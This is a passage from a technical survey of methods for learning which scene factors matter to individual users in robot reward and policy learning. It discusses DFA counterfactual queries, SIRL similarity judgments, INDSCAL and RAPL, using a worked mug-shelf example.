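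Their alternative learns a separate reward for each group and trains one policy to do as well as possible for whichever group is worst off. On the same two groups, its replies beat the original model's 57.5 and 60 per cent of the time, compared with 55 and 45 per cent for the pooled reward at ten to one. It also satisfied both groups in the film-review experiment, because a review can be both short and positive. But B and C want the mug on different shelves, so the most that one shared policy can guarantee the worse-off user is an even chance of getting the shelf they want.

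### Hard and soft invariances

The remaining reply is that we could discourage the model from using colour without forbidding it. A hard invariance removes the information or builds the equality R(g·x) = R(x) into the model, for example by converting every image to greyscale. A soft invariance only penalises dependence on colour during training. In *Feature Dropout*, Tamkin, Glasgow and colleagues (2022) point out that researchers training general-purpose image models usually shift the hues of images at random rather than convert them to greyscale, because some later tasks, such as identifying birds, need colour.

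Their experiments suggest that a soft invariance can leave information intact. They superimposed digits on photographs and trained a representation to match altered copies of each image, using alterations that sometimes obscured the digit. Simple classifiers trained on that representation still identified the digit 94 per cent of the time, against 87 per cent with standard alterations, and the photographed object 69 per cent of the time, against 59 per cent. In a version with letters, the classifiers did slightly better than with standard alterations on the letters and slightly worse on the objects. However, the classifiers learned from a large labeled dataset, whereas user B might answer only a few dozen questions.

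Whether B's answers can overcome a soft invariance depends on how the penalty grows. Let m be the margin by which the model favours B's correct shelf, so that repainting a mug changes its score by m. Suppose B gives n consistent answers and training minimizes

n × log(1 + e^(−m)) + λm

with a fixed penalty weight λ. The best m stays at exactly zero until n exceeds 2λ. With λ = 10, B's first 20 answers have no effect on how the model treats colour. After 40 answers the model predicts B's choices with 75 per cent confidence, and after 200 with 95 per cent. Enough data can indeed overcome this penalty, but B has to supply it, while A pays nothing.

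If the penalty instead applies to every example, it grows with the data. Training then minimizes log(1 + e^(−m)) + λm on average, and for any λ of 0.5 or more the best m is zero however many answers B gives, so the soft penalty acts as a hard constraint. Repainting every clip has the same result, because each new true label comes with a false one. A penalty on the square of m always leaves some margin in B's favour, although a heavy weight can make that margin smaller than ordinary training error. The masking loss in a later section is also a soft invariance, but it applies to factors inferred for a particular user.

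### What the policy still has to perceive

A factor that doesn't affect the reward may still be essential for carrying out the task. None of the mug owners cares which way the handles point, but the robot has to turn its gripper to match or it will drop the mugs. The equation R(g·x) = R(x) means that two completed behaviours have the same reward, but it does not imply that the same actions would produce both. Colour can matter in the same way even for user A, if the robot has to find a red mug on a red tablecloth.

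The two kinds of augmentation rest on different assumptions. If you repaint the mugs in a pair of clips and keep the user's answer, you assume only that colour doesn't affect that user's reward. Altering a demonstration and keeping its actions also assumes that those actions still work, so Peng and colleagues reuse the actions for a ceramic mug on a glass one only if the glass mug has a similar size and shape. A designer therefore needs one list of irrelevant factors for the reward and another for the policy. A representation used for both can safely discard only the factors on both lists.

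## Asking users which factors matter by showing counterfactual demonstrations

A designer can't write either list with confidence before the robot is in someone's home, but the person who lives there may be able to help. In 2023, Peng and colleagues proposed Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation (DFA), a method in which the robot asks its user about a factor after that factor has made it fail.

They distinguish two kinds of change between the factory and the home. The scene can change, as in their glass mug example. The reward can also change, as when the factory trained the robot to fetch apples but its owner will take any fruit.

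### From a failure to a question

The procedure has five steps:

1. The robot attempts the task, and the user says whether it failed.
2. If it failed, the user demonstrates the task once in the same scene.
3. The system edits the starting scene in various ways, runs the robot's policy in each edited version, and looks for the smallest edit that makes the policy act as the user did.
4. The user compares the failed run with the successful one and says whether the edited factor should matter.
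5. If the user says it shouldn't, the system copies the demonstration for every value of that factor, keeps the actions the same, and trains the policy further on the copies.

The cycle repeats until the user reports no failure. The successful run in step 3 is a counterfactual demonstration because it shows what the robot would have done in a slightly different scene. The user's own demonstration is the target for the search, since the robot can't yet succeed in the original scene.

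If the user says the factor should matter, the system makes no copies and has only the single demonstration as new training data.

### The smallest edit

Let Φ(s) be a list of the factors in scene s, with an entry for each property of each object. Let s₀′ be the scene in which the robot failed and s₀ᶜᶠ an edited version of it. The search solves

minimize Σ 1[Φ(s₀′)ᵢⱼ ≠ Φ(s₀ᶜᶠ)ᵢⱼ], summed over objects i and properties j

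subject to |aₜᶜᶠ − aₜʰ| < ε at every time step t

where aₜʰ is the user's action at step t and aₜᶜᶠ is the policy's action in the edited scene. The sum counts how many entries the edit changed. The constraint rejects any edit that leaves the policy's actions further than ε from the user's.

Suppose the robot crashes while fetching a blue glass mug from a room with a cat in it, and ε is 0.1. With invented numbers, the search might produce this:

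| Edited scene | Entries changed | Largest gap from the user's actions | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0 | 0.90 | No |
| Red mug | 1 | 0.90 | No |
| No cat | 1 | 0.85 | No |
| Ceramic mug | 1 | 0.04 | Yes |
| Metal mug | 1 | 0.06 | Yes |
| Red ceramic mug | 2 | 0.04 | Yes |

The ceramic and metal mugs tie for the smallest allowed edit, and both identify material as the factor in question, so the robot asks the owner whether material should matter. If the owner says no, the system makes copies of the demonstration with ceramic, metal and glass mugs.

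If removing the cat had also worked, the search would have produced two explanations, with no way to choose between them. This is one reason Peng and colleagues show the user both runs and ask for confirmation.

The search can find only factors that the policy responds to. Suppose the factory taught the robot to put every mug on the low shelf and randomized the mugs' colours, so that the policy ignores colour. User B, who wants red mugs high, sees a red mug go low and demonstrates the right placement. Changing the mug's colour won't make this policy choose the high shelf, so the search doesn't identify colour as a factor and the robot never asks about it. B's demonstration still enters the training data, but nothing marks colour as the reason for it. DFA can therefore add an invariance that the policy lacks, but it has no step for removing one that the policy shouldn't have.

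### Can people name the cause themselves?

A simpler method would be to ask users to list the factors that matter, without showing them counterfactuals. Peng and colleagues tried this in a pilot with five people, each of whom saw five tasks in VIMA, a simulated setting where a robot arm puts one object on another. None of the five identified the correct set of factors more often than chance.

Two of them listed too many factors, adding the colours of both objects for "pick up the flower and put it on the pan" because they weren't sure what would affect the robot. The other three listed too few. For "pick up the object and put it on the blue pan", they chose the target's colour but not its shape, apparently because they assumed the target would be a pan.

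Listing too little is worse than listing too much, because a robot that used the answer would train on copies in which the object goes on a blue bowl, rather than just miss some useful copies. But only five people were asked, and the main study gave people an easier task, which was to name the cause of one failure rather than list everything that matters.

Experts can also guess wrongly about what will make a policy fail. *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes a real robot arm trained on more than 3,000 demonstrations. Changing the table's height by a few centimetres cut its success rate from about 65 per cent to about 10, while a person standing close to the table made almost no difference. Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues note that one might plausibly have predicted the reverse.

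### The main study

Peng and colleagues used VIMA and two simpler simulations. In 2D Navigation, an agent moves to a coloured goal. In Minigrid, it picks up a key, unlocks a door and goes to a goal. Colour is the only editable property in the two simpler simulations and has four main values, while VIMA has 29 shapes and 81 colours.

The researchers changed an object's colour or shape, added a distracting object, or changed something the editor couldn't alter, such as an object's location. Twenty people took part in person at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Each completed 12 tasks, six of them in VIMA, for a total of 240 responses.

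For each task, participants watched the robot fail, named the object and property they thought had caused the failure, and said whether that property should matter. People who saw a counterfactual demonstration named the cause significantly more accurately than people who saw only the failure (p < 0.001 in all three settings). The difference was largest in VIMA, which has by far the most possible causes. The accuracy rates appear only in a bar chart.

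This result is less surprising than it may seem because the counterfactual differs from the failed scene in the factor the participant has to name, so the task is similar to spotting the difference between two pictures. The result still shows that ordinary users can understand this kind of explanation, which the method requires.

The paper is also unclear about whether the same people saw both conditions. It calls the experiment "between-subject", meaning that different people saw each condition, but then describes showing the failure alone and "next" showing the counterfactual and repeating the questions. The total of 240 responses fits separate groups, since 20 people answering 12 tasks twice would have given 480. If the same people did answer twice, some of the improvement could have come from seeing the task a second time. Either way, the chi-squared test treats a person's answers to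 different tasks as independent, which probably makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

No participant controlled a robot. The "user's" actions came from an oracle, which always supplies a correct demonstration. Demonstrations from real users would make the search harder because the constraint compares actions step by step. If user A carries a mug round the left side of a table and the policy goes round the right, no change to the mug will make the two sets of actions match, even if A doesn't care about the route. Peng and colleagues mention distance measures that compare whole trajectories as an alternative. These would presumably help more with differences in timing than in route.

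### From better answers to better policies

The next experiment tested whether more accurate answers improve the policy. Peng and colleagues compared four ways of choosing what to vary in the copied demonstrations: at random, as accurately as people who saw only failures, as accurately as people who saw counterfactuals, and always correctly. They tested each policy on ten new tasks drawn from the intended goal. More accurate feedback made the extra training more efficient.

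In the two human conditions, the system didn't use each participant's own answers. It varied the correct factor at the rate that group had identified it, and a random factor the rest of the time. The comparison also included only tasks in which the changed factor was irrelevant, so it measures how much a correct invariance helps, but not how much a false one harms a user who cares about the factor.

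The study gives some evidence of how often such false invariances would arise. In half the tasks with a changed object or a new distractor, the assigned goal made the changed factor relevant, as in "go to the yellow goal". Participants correctly rejected the proposed invariance in 79 per cent of these cases but failed to reject it in the other 21 per cent. Their answers differed significantly from those for tasks in which the factor was irrelevant.

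The researchers assigned the goals, so the 79 per cent measures how well people apply an instruction that often names the relevant factor, not how well they know their own preferences. User B, who has sorted mugs by colour for years, might do better than the participants, while somebody who has never thought about glass mugs might do worse.

### The list, the search and the all-or-one limit

DFA needs a list of the factors that can vary. Peng and colleagues don't require the list to be complete, but the search can't propose a factor that isn't on it. If the robot fails because of a chip in a mug's rim and the list covers only shape, colour and material, the user gets no useful counterfactual. Similarity queries, which the next section describes, don't require named factors.

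The search is exhaustive. Each object in VIMA has 28 other shapes and 80 other colours, so a scene with two objects allows 216 edits that change one property and 16,144 that change two. Peng and colleagues reduced the work by giving the search privileged information about the order in which to examine objects, and by checking whether an object's presence affected the policy before trying its other shapes and colours. They acknowledge that a brute-force search may not be practical and suggest learning from earlier tasks which edits to try first.

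A more basic limit is that an invariance in DFA covers either one value of a factor or all of them, so a user can't express "blue and green, but not red", an example from the paper. With four colours, DFA can represent only five of the 15 non-empty sets of acceptable colours: each colour alone, and all four together. A user who accepts blue and green must either give up the useful green copies or allow false red ones. The robot could ask about each colour separately, but with 81 colours this would no longer be quick.

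### Newer image editors

Peng and colleagues tested DFA only in simulation, where a program can change a mug's material by changing a setting. MIT AeroAstro's article on the work, *A faster way to teach a robot*, lists two next goals: using real robots and creating data faster with generative models. Editing an image from a written instruction has since become much easier. *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026) used the image editor Qwen-Image-3.0 to change one object or attribute at a time in pictures for a question-answering test. The edits succeeded in 4,396 of 5,079 attempts (86.6 per cent). The editing took 16.94 hours with two workers and cost about 643 yuan.

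That is about 12 seconds and 0.13 yuan per attempt. At the same rate, making all 216 single edits of a two-object VIMA scene would take about 43 minutes and cost 27 yuan. The double edits would take about 54 hours. More workers would shorten both times, but an owner is unlikely to wait even 43 minutes for the robot's first question, so a practical system would still need a good guess about which edits to try first.

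An editor may also change more than it was supposed to. If turning a glass mug into a ceramic one also brightens the table, the robot may succeed because of the brightness and then ask its owner about material. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) describes software that guards against this by marking the region the edit should affect, then requiring enough change inside it and very little outside. Majumdar and colleagues instead generated four versions of each edit to their robot images and had a vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text, choose the best or reject them all.

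But DFA needs more than still images, because the search has to run the policy from the edited scene to the end of the task. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team used a video model to simulate such runs. They used a written description to edit an overhead photograph of a real scene, generated matching views for the robot's other three cameras, and had the video model predict what the cameras would see as the policy acted.

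The team compared the predictions with more than 1,600 real trials. For their strongest policy, they correctly predicted that a new object to handle would lower the success rate the most, followed by a new background and then distracting toys. Across these changes, predicted and actual success rates had a correlation of 0.86.

This comes close to a counterfactual demonstration for a real kitchen, but the clips last only eight seconds, and objects sometimes appear from nowhere. The predicted success rates were also lower than the real ones. That bias could make a DFA-style search miss the right answer, because the simulated robot might fail even after the correct edit. People also had to judge whether each simulated run had succeeded.

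A quicker test doesn't require a full run. In *It's Not Just More Demos*, D'urso, Roy and colleagues (2026) altered the background, lighting, surfaces or clutter in a simulated scene and measured "action drift", the average change in the action the policy chose at the same moment. Across alterations, drift had a rank correlation of 0.95 with failure in a cube-stacking task and 0.88 in a task where one arm passes a cube to another.

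The researchers then selected training examples that produced large and varied changes in the policy's actions. In the cube-passing task, 20 such examples raised the average success rate under altered conditions from 30 to 96 per cent. With 20 random examples, the rate was 56 per cent. These are averages over three training runs, and the researchers do not claim statistical significance.

Action drift could shorten DFA's questioning by identifying the factors worth asking about. But D'urso and colleagues hand-picked alterations they judged irrelevant to the task, without consulting users. The testers also chose the factors in the two DeepMind projects. Better editing tools have made it easier to show people counterfactuals, but none of these three projects used them to ask people what they want.

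Tools for making the augmented copies in DFA's last step have a related limitation. *Augmentron* (2026) keeps visual changes consistent over time and across cameras, which copies of a real demonstration require. Replacing half of a real training set with its output improved results on three physical tasks. But it preserves the robot and the task objects, as does *RoboAug*, which alters only the parts of the image not needed to determine the action. Neither tool would therefore change a mug's colour or material, which is what user A and user B disagree about.

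### Other ways of involving the user

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) replaced the search through a list of edits with a learned model. The user names the action they wanted, and the model generates a picture of the scene in which the agent would have chosen it. In a randomized study, participants watched an agent fail to make coffee in a simple game and saw snapshots of its run. The 37 who also saw the generated pictures understood the agent's policy significantly better than the 33 who did not.

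The agent was deliberately trained on one fixed layout, so moving a single object was enough to make it fail. Real failures may have less obvious causes. Singh and colleagues also want users to respond to the explanation by changing the agent's surroundings, whereas DFA changes the policy. For example, if a robot failed because of the colour of A's mugs, their approach would have A replace the mugs.

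Users can also indicate what matters while they teach, before anything goes wrong. In *CIVIL* (2025), by Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, people attach small markers to the relevant objects and describe the task aloud as they guide a real robot arm.

Ten participants taught the arm to put a cup under a coffee machine, with five minutes for each method. They gave fewer demonstrations with markers and speech, about nine compared with about 11 without, but the resulting policy brought the cup to the machine in more than 77 per cent of tests, against about 40 per cent for ordinary imitation.

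These participants did something that seems close to what the five people in the VIMA pilot could not do. Pointing at a cup is probably easier than deciding in the abstract whether its colour and shape matter, and eight of the ten participants had interacted with robots before. Dai and colleagues still expect users to forget important objects or mention irrelevant ones in more complicated tasks, and suggest that the robot could prompt them. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) describe a robot that asks about features its user's demonstrations conveyed poorly. They call DFA the closest earlier work to their own.

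The coffee-machine study did not test personalized invariances, because everyone taught the same task and the researchers pooled the demonstrations before training. As in the DFA study, the participants were explaining a goal that somebody else had given them.

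## Learning what matters from similarity judgments

*SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) replaces a list of factors like DFA's with people's judgments of which behaviours are alike. If a person calls two behaviours alike even though they look different on screen, the differences presumably matter little to that person. SIRL stands for similarity-based implicit representation learning, where "implicit" means that nobody has to put the factors into words.

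### Three trajectories and a loss

A similarity query shows a person three trajectories, each a recording of the robot's motion from start to finish, and asks which two are most alike. Bobu and colleagues chose this form because people are better at judging relative similarity than absolute similarity.

Let φ(x) be the representation of trajectory x, and let d(x, y) = ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖² be the squared distance between two representations. The triplet loss takes an anchor x, a positive example y that should lie close to it, and a negative example z that should lie further away:

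ℓ(x, y, z) = max(d(x, y) − d(x, z) + α, 0)

The loss is zero when z is further from x than y is by at least the margin α. A person who picks two trajectories as alike doesn't say which is the anchor, so SIRL uses each in turn. If the person picks x and y and leaves out z, SIRL adds ℓ(x, y, z) + ℓ(y, x, z) to the total loss. Training adjusts φ to reduce this total, which moves x and y together and z away from both.

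The researchers then freeze φ, the shared representation learned from similarity answers, and fit a separate reward on top of it for each user. They fit these rewards to each user's answers to ordinary preference comparisons, using the Bradley–Terry formula.

Contrastive learning in computer vision can use the same kind of loss, but the designer decides what counts as similar. The designer takes a photograph as the anchor, a recoloured copy as the positive example and a different photograph as the negative one. This trains the representation to treat the two colourings as alike, even if colour matters to the user. SIRL uses people's answers instead, so its invariances are elicited rather than designer-fixed. Bobu and colleagues see the two approaches as complementary and suggest that expert-designed alterations could eliminate many spurious features, with similarity queries refining what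 remains. This would be a problem for User B if colour were among the features eliminated.

### Simulated judges

The first tests used two simulations. In one, a robot crosses a five-by-five grid containing two obstacles and a laptop. In the other, a seven-jointed arm moves over a table near a laptop and a person, and each trajectory consists of 2,037 numbers. The network compresses every trajectory to six numbers. In each simulation, a simulated judge cared about four features. For the arm, these were its height above the table, whether it held objects upright, and its distances from the laptop and the person. The judge answered each query by picking the two trajectories whose feature values were closest.

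Bobu and colleagues compared SIRL with four other ways of getting a representation:

- an autoencoder, which learns to compress and reconstruct trajectories without any human input
- a network that learns the rewards of 10 or 50 simulated people at once, and picks up a representation on the way
- a network that learns the reward of one ideal person who weighs all four features equally
- a random network with no training.

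The preference-based networks received as many preference answers as SIRL received similarity answers, from 100 to 1,000.

Feature prediction error measures how well a linear formula can recover the four true features from the frozen representation. Test preference accuracy is the share of new choices that a reward built on the representation predicts correctly, averaged over 20 simulated users. With 1,000 queries, SIRL did better than every alternative on both measures in both simulations. With only 100 queries about the arm, SIRL predicted preferences no better than the autoencoder when it started from an autoencoder, and no better than chance when it started from scratch.

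The random network often beat those trained on preferences. Bobu and colleagues suggest that the preference-trained networks had learned features that merely correlated with the rewards in their data, and that a wrongly biased representation is worse than an untrained one. This may be a reason for designers to leave out an invariance they doubt, although an untrained network of this kind doesn't preserve every factor equally well either.

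### Ten people

The user study kept the arm but reduced the features to two, height above the table and distance from the laptop. Ten people aged 20 to 28, most with a technical background, each answered 100 similarity queries. Each participant then received a scenario, such as smoke in the kitchen that made it important for the arm to stay high above the table, and answered 100 preference queries. Seventy of those answers trained that person's reward, and the other 30 tested it.

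A representation trained on all participants' similarity answers predicted the two features about twice as well as a random network. It also predicted people's choices better (p = 0.025). To test whether this works for new people, the researchers trained a representation on nine participants' answers and tested it on the tenth's preferences, repeating this for each participant. The result was almost the same (p = 0.043), and they conclude that similarity answers can be crowdsourced.

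The improvement was much smaller than in simulation. The researchers partly blame the interface, which showed three-dimensional paths in a flat view, so two trajectories could look alike from one angle and different from another. Some participants also struggled to judge similarity when two trajectories matched in height but not in distance from the laptop, whereas the simulated judge used a fixed rule for adding up the differences. Noise in the preference answers also contributed, since accuracy rose slightly for both representations when simulated preferences replaced the participants' own.

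The newcomer test provides little evidence about disagreement over which factors matter. All ten participants, including the one left out of the training data, had heard the same description of the same two features before answering anything, and Bobu and colleagues concede that they had almost "engineered" the participants' internal representation. A harder test would hold out somebody who cares about a feature that the rest ignore.

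### When users pick different pairs

SIRL's central assumption is that the features are shared and only their importance changes. Bobu and colleagues give the example of a robot carrying coffee, which should keep a full mug away from a laptop but may bring a nearly empty one close to it to save space. Distance from the laptop matters in both cases, but with opposite signs.

Users B and C fit this assumption well. Suppose the robot shows three finished placements:

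- x: a blue mug on the low shelf
- y: a red mug on the low shelf
- z: a blue mug on the high shelf

Suppose also that B and C notice colour first. Both pair x with z because the two mugs are blue, even though B wants blue mugs low and C wants them high. Their similarity answers agree, so pooling those answers doesn't cancel colour out the way pooling their preferences did. The shared representation keeps colour, and each user's own reward determines whether blue mugs should go low or high.

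User A pairs x with y, because both mugs are on the low shelf. To see what the pooled loss does with A's answer and B's, suppose the representation stores colour and shelf along separate directions. Let a be the squared distance produced by a change of colour and b the squared distance produced by a change of shelf, so that y and z are a + b apart. With α = 1, the losses are

A's answer: max(a − b + 1, 0) + max(1 − b, 0)

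B's answer: max(b − a + 1, 0) + max(1 − a, 0)

The table gives the loss for four possible representations, first for each answer and then for two pools of ten answers.

| Colour distance a | Shelf distance b | A's answer | B's answer | Five from A, five from B | Nine from A, one from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 15 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 10 | 18 |

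No representation satisfies both users, because the first terms of the two losses always add up to at least 2. When the pool is evenly split, the loss is lowest for any representation in which both distances are at least 1 and differ by no more than 1. The answers then do not determine whether colour or shelf matters more.

When A gives nine answers and B gives one, the best representation has to give the shelf more weight than colour, but it still keeps colour. The representation in the first row, which ignores colour, has a loss of 3, compared with 2 for the third row. The majority decides which factor produces the larger distance, but a single dissenting answer is enough to keep the minority's factor in the representation. In this respect, pooled similarity judgments serve B much better than a pooled reward does.

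This puts A at a disadvantage, because A's answer has zero loss in both the first row and the third. The answer only requires colour to count for less than the shelf, so even a pool of only As would not force the representation to ignore colour. A has to use preference answers to teach the reward model to ignore it.

This calculation covers one triplet and assumes that the network has room for both factors. SIRL's representation had six numbers for four features. A large population might care about dozens of features, and training would have to drop some, presumably those that few people mention. If nobody in the pool resembles B, nothing in the similarity answers trains the network to keep colour. If the representation loses colour, the earlier proof applies, and no number of preference answers from B will restore it.

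### A separate weight for each person

Psychologists faced this problem long before roboticists did. In multidimensional scaling, a researcher collects judgments of how similar things are and draws a map on which similar things lie close together. Willem Heiser explains in a 2016 commentary for the Psychometric Society that early studies usually averaged the judgments across people and treated individual differences as random variation. In 1963, Tucker and Messick proposed grouping people by "points of view" and making a map for each group. J. Douglas Carroll and Jih-Jie Chang (1970) repeated the criticism that this was little better than mapping everybody separately, and thought it would be very surprising if the maps had nothing in common.

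Their method, individual-differences scaling or INDSCAL, uses one map but lets each person stretch or shrink its axes. The distance between things j and k for person i is

d_i(j, k)² = Σ_t w_it (x_jt − x_kt)²

where x_jt is the position of thing j on axis t, and w_it is the importance of that axis to person i. A weight of zero means that the person ignores the axis, which is an invariance in the sense used here. Horan had published the model a year earlier, but Carroll and Chang found a practical way to fit it. Their algorithm starts with guesses, holds all but one set of unknowns fixed, solves for that set by linear regression, and moves on to the next until the numbers settle.

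In the mug example, if a change of colour and a change of shelf are each one unit on the shared map, A can have a weight of 0 on colour and 1 on shelf, and B can have weights of 2 and 1. For A, the two low mugs are then at squared distance 0 and the two blue mugs at 1. For B, the squared distances are 2 and 1. With these weights, both users' answers have zero triplet loss, which no single representation could achieve.

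Personal weights also make the axes easier to interpret. Rotating the whole map doesn't change ordinary distances, so nothing in SIRL's loss makes any one of its six numbers correspond to colour. When people weight the axes differently, rotating the map generally makes the fit worse. If the axes match recognizable factors, a researcher could then identify a person's invariance set from the axes that person weights at zero.

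B and C would still have identical weights, because a similarity judgment doesn't reveal which of two things a person prefers. The method therefore complements preference learning. It also needs similarity answers from every user, whereas new users in SIRL gave none. *SIRL* cites other work on human similarity judgments but uses one unweighted distance for all users.

When people really do perceive things in the same way, sharing that distance reduces the number of comparisons needed from each user. *One for All* (2022) analyses users who have a common distance but different ideal points, the spots on the map they like best. Learning a separate distance for each user takes a number of comparisons that grows with d², where d is the number of dimensions. With a shared distance, the number per user grows only with d, as it does when learning the ideal point alone. This saving depends on the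 assumption that users share a distance, which A and B violate. Researchers are still studying an intermediate position, with shared axes and personal weights, which *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (2026) examines with data on faces, artworks, photographs and jokes.

### RAPL: one user's visual representation

A more direct solution is to train a representation for one person. In *What Matters to You?*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2023) introduced representation-aligned preference-based learning (RAPL). It starts from a vision encoder, a network that turns images into lists of numbers, and adjusts it to suit the robot's end user. Their opening example is a user who wants plates stacked by colour.

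RAPL also learns from triplets, but it defines similarity by preference. The user ranks three videos, and training treats the best as the anchor, the second as the positive example and the worst as the negative one. If these are x, y and z, the model's probability that y is closer than z to x is

e^(−d(x, y)) / (e^(−d(x, y)) + e^(−d(x, z)))

and training makes the user's rankings as probable as possible. The distance d comes from optimal transport, a method that matches the frames of one video to those of another at the lowest total cost. RAPL then rewards the robot for producing frames that match a video of preferred behaviour, as measured in the adjusted representation. The preference answers teach the robot what to look at, and the preferred video shows it what to aim for.

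B likes a blue mug on the low shelf and a red mug on the high one, but dislikes a red mug on the low shelf. B's answers therefore lead RAPL to move the two mugs B likes closer together in its representation, although they differ in both colour and position. This suits B, but if training merges them completely, nobody can use the same representation to learn A's reward, which must score them differently. SIRL asks people to judge similarity without a particular preference in mind so that its representation can serve more than one task and user.

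Tian and colleagues tested RAPL with simulated users. In one task, a robot arm had to push two objects to a goal together instead of one at a time. Trained with RAPL on 150 rankings, the robot succeeded about 70 per cent of the time, roughly as often as a robot trained on the true reward. With 25 rankings, it succeeded about 45 per cent of the time. Robots trained with the alternative rewards rarely succeeded more than 10 per cent of the time. One of those rewards was learned from the same 150 rankings but scored images directly, without the ten expert demonstrations that RAPL matches against. Several others did match demonstrations, but their encoders had not learned from the user's rankings, so RAPL's advantage doesn't come from the demonstrations alone.

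A harder version added cubes and varied the objects' colours. The simulated user wanted the rectangular blocks pushed together and didn't care about colour. RAPL's reward had an average rank correlation of 0.61 with the true reward, compared with 0.26 for the reward that scored images directly. The method can evidently learn to ignore colour for a user like A. The paper includes no matching experiment with a user like B, although its introduction mentions coloured plates.

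*Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (Tian, Wu and colleagues, 2024) extended the earlier work with a real robot and real rankings. For each of three tasks, an end user ranked just 20 examples. RAPL used these to generate 200 artificial rankings to train the policy. The table gives the percentage of 15 trials in which the robot behaved as the user wanted.

| Training | Lift a cup by its handle | Place a fork gently in a bowl | Hold a bag of chips by its edge |
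|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| RAPL, 20 human rankings | 80 | 50 | 70 |
| Direct reward, 20 human rankings | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| 100 human rankings | 70 | 70 | 60 |

Each figure comes from 15 trials, so a gap of ten points is one or two trials. RAPL's results are therefore hard to distinguish from those with a hundred human rankings, except perhaps on the fork. RAPL still saves considerable effort, since Tian and colleagues took about a day to collect 200 rankings for one task. But each task had one stated preference, and few people would want the chips squeezed. It is untested whether 20 rankings would also be enough to distinguish two reasonable users, one who cares about colour and one who doesn't. In 2023, Tian and colleagues left feedback from several people to future work.

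### Successors in 2025 and 2026

Later methods have mostly made the answers easier to collect, or the rewards more robust, while still using one representation for everyone. Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025), in *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, object that similarity queries are tedious and have no obvious connection to what the user wants to do. They let 25 people customize the sounds, screen animations and head movements of a small robot that helps find lost items. Participants browsed up to a hundred options at a time and tried out the ones that looked interesting. The method treats two options that a person tried as alike, and an option they ignored as different, then applies the same symmetric triplet loss as SIRL. Participants averaged about 73 exploratory actions, which took 9 seconds each, compared with 27 seconds for choosing a favourite from three options.

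The test was more realistic than SIRL's because 42 new people ranked options by their own tastes rather than by an assigned preference. Features from the browsing data, combined with an autoencoder, predicted choices best for animations and sounds but only tied with a random network for head movements. People also explored options that had little to do with their own final choices, and Dennler and colleagues think these explorations still reflected what other users would like. This helps in learning a representation meant for everybody, but it makes the same data a poor guide to what any one person ignores.

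*Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) comes closer to RAPL. It summarizes all the preferred trajectories in a dataset as a single point and rewards a robot for behaviour near that point. The network learns to give less weight to patterns that don't reliably separate preferred trajectories from the rest, which protects it against mislabeled examples. If the dataset mixed A's answers with a few of B's, the network might give less weight to B's colour rule for the same reason.

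Two methods from 2026 represent differences between users only in the reward. *Improving through Interaction* (2026) models each user's reward as a weighted sum of shared features. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) trains one encoder on trajectories from all users, freezes it, and fits a separate reward to each cluster of users, because one person's labels are too few and too noisy to fit a reward for that person alone. Both methods can accommodate B and C if the shared features include colour, but neither by itself gives A a representation that leaves out colour.

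All the triplet methods also record indifference poorly. Suppose A is shown a red, a blue and a green mug, all on the low shelf, and asked which two are most alike. A has no basis for choosing and presumably picks at random. Over many random picks, the triplet loss is the same whether the three colours share one point or sit equally far apart, so the representation learns nothing from the query that should best reveal A's indifference. Allowing the answer "all the same" would help. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) includes a similar option in paired comparisons, where its simulated judge calls two states equivalent if their values differ by no more than 0.01. Real people would have to decide for themselves which differences are too small to mention.

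## Inferring a user's relevant factors from demonstrations and language

People show a good deal about what matters to them without answering any queries. Someone who walks straight over a shirt on the floor but detours around a power drill evidently treats the two differently. The detour doesn't show whether they want to protect the drill or their toes, and only the second is also a reason to avoid a brick.

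Several methods since 2024 have used a large language model to guess why a user acted as they did. The model can often suggest a reason because it has learned from an enormous amount of human writing. But its suggestions reflect what people are usually like, and a particular user may be different.

### From an instruction to a list of relevant objects

The simplest method, language-guided abstraction (LGA), uses only the instruction to decide what is relevant (Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024, *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions*). Andi Peng, who was also first author of DFA, led this work and three of the later methods.

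LGA first turns the robot's camera image into a list of objects and their properties. GPT-4 then labels each object type and each colour as possibly relevant to the instruction or not. The system uses these labels to produce an image in which the pixels of relevant objects are ones and all others are zeros. The robot learns to imitate demonstrations from this masked image and never receives the instruction itself.

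For "something that can hold water", the correct list contains pans, bowls and containers of every colour. Eighteen people from the MIT community made lists like this by hand. Policies trained on GPT-4's lists succeeded about as often as those trained on the participants' lists, and using GPT-4 took significantly less human time (p < 0.001).

LGA's list depends on the instruction, not on the person who gave it. For the instruction "throw away the can", the list includes the can and the bin but leaves out a drill on the floor. The robot then can't learn to avoid the drill, no matter how often the user avoids it.

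### Asking why the behaviour changed

*Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024) added evidence from demonstrations to account for differences between users. Its method, PLGA, searches for pairs of scenes in which the user behaved differently even though the instruction gives no reason to.

Suppose a user demonstrates "throw away the can" in two rooms that differ only in what is on the floor. The user crosses a shirt in one room and goes round a drill in the other. PLGA then works as follows:

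1. The system measures the distance between the two trajectories. It continues only if this exceeds a threshold (about 0.2 in the experiments) and LGA's masked image is the same for both starting scenes. Here the images match because LGA has removed both the shirt and the drill.
2. It gives GPT-4 a description of what the scenes share and how they differ, along with the fact that the user took a different trajectory in each. GPT-4 returns a list of preferences that might explain the change, with confidence scores that add up to 1.
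3. It computes the entropy of these scores, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is low when one proposal dominates and high when several are about equally likely. If the entropy is below 1.0, the system accepts the top proposal. Otherwise the robot asks the user to describe the preference in words.
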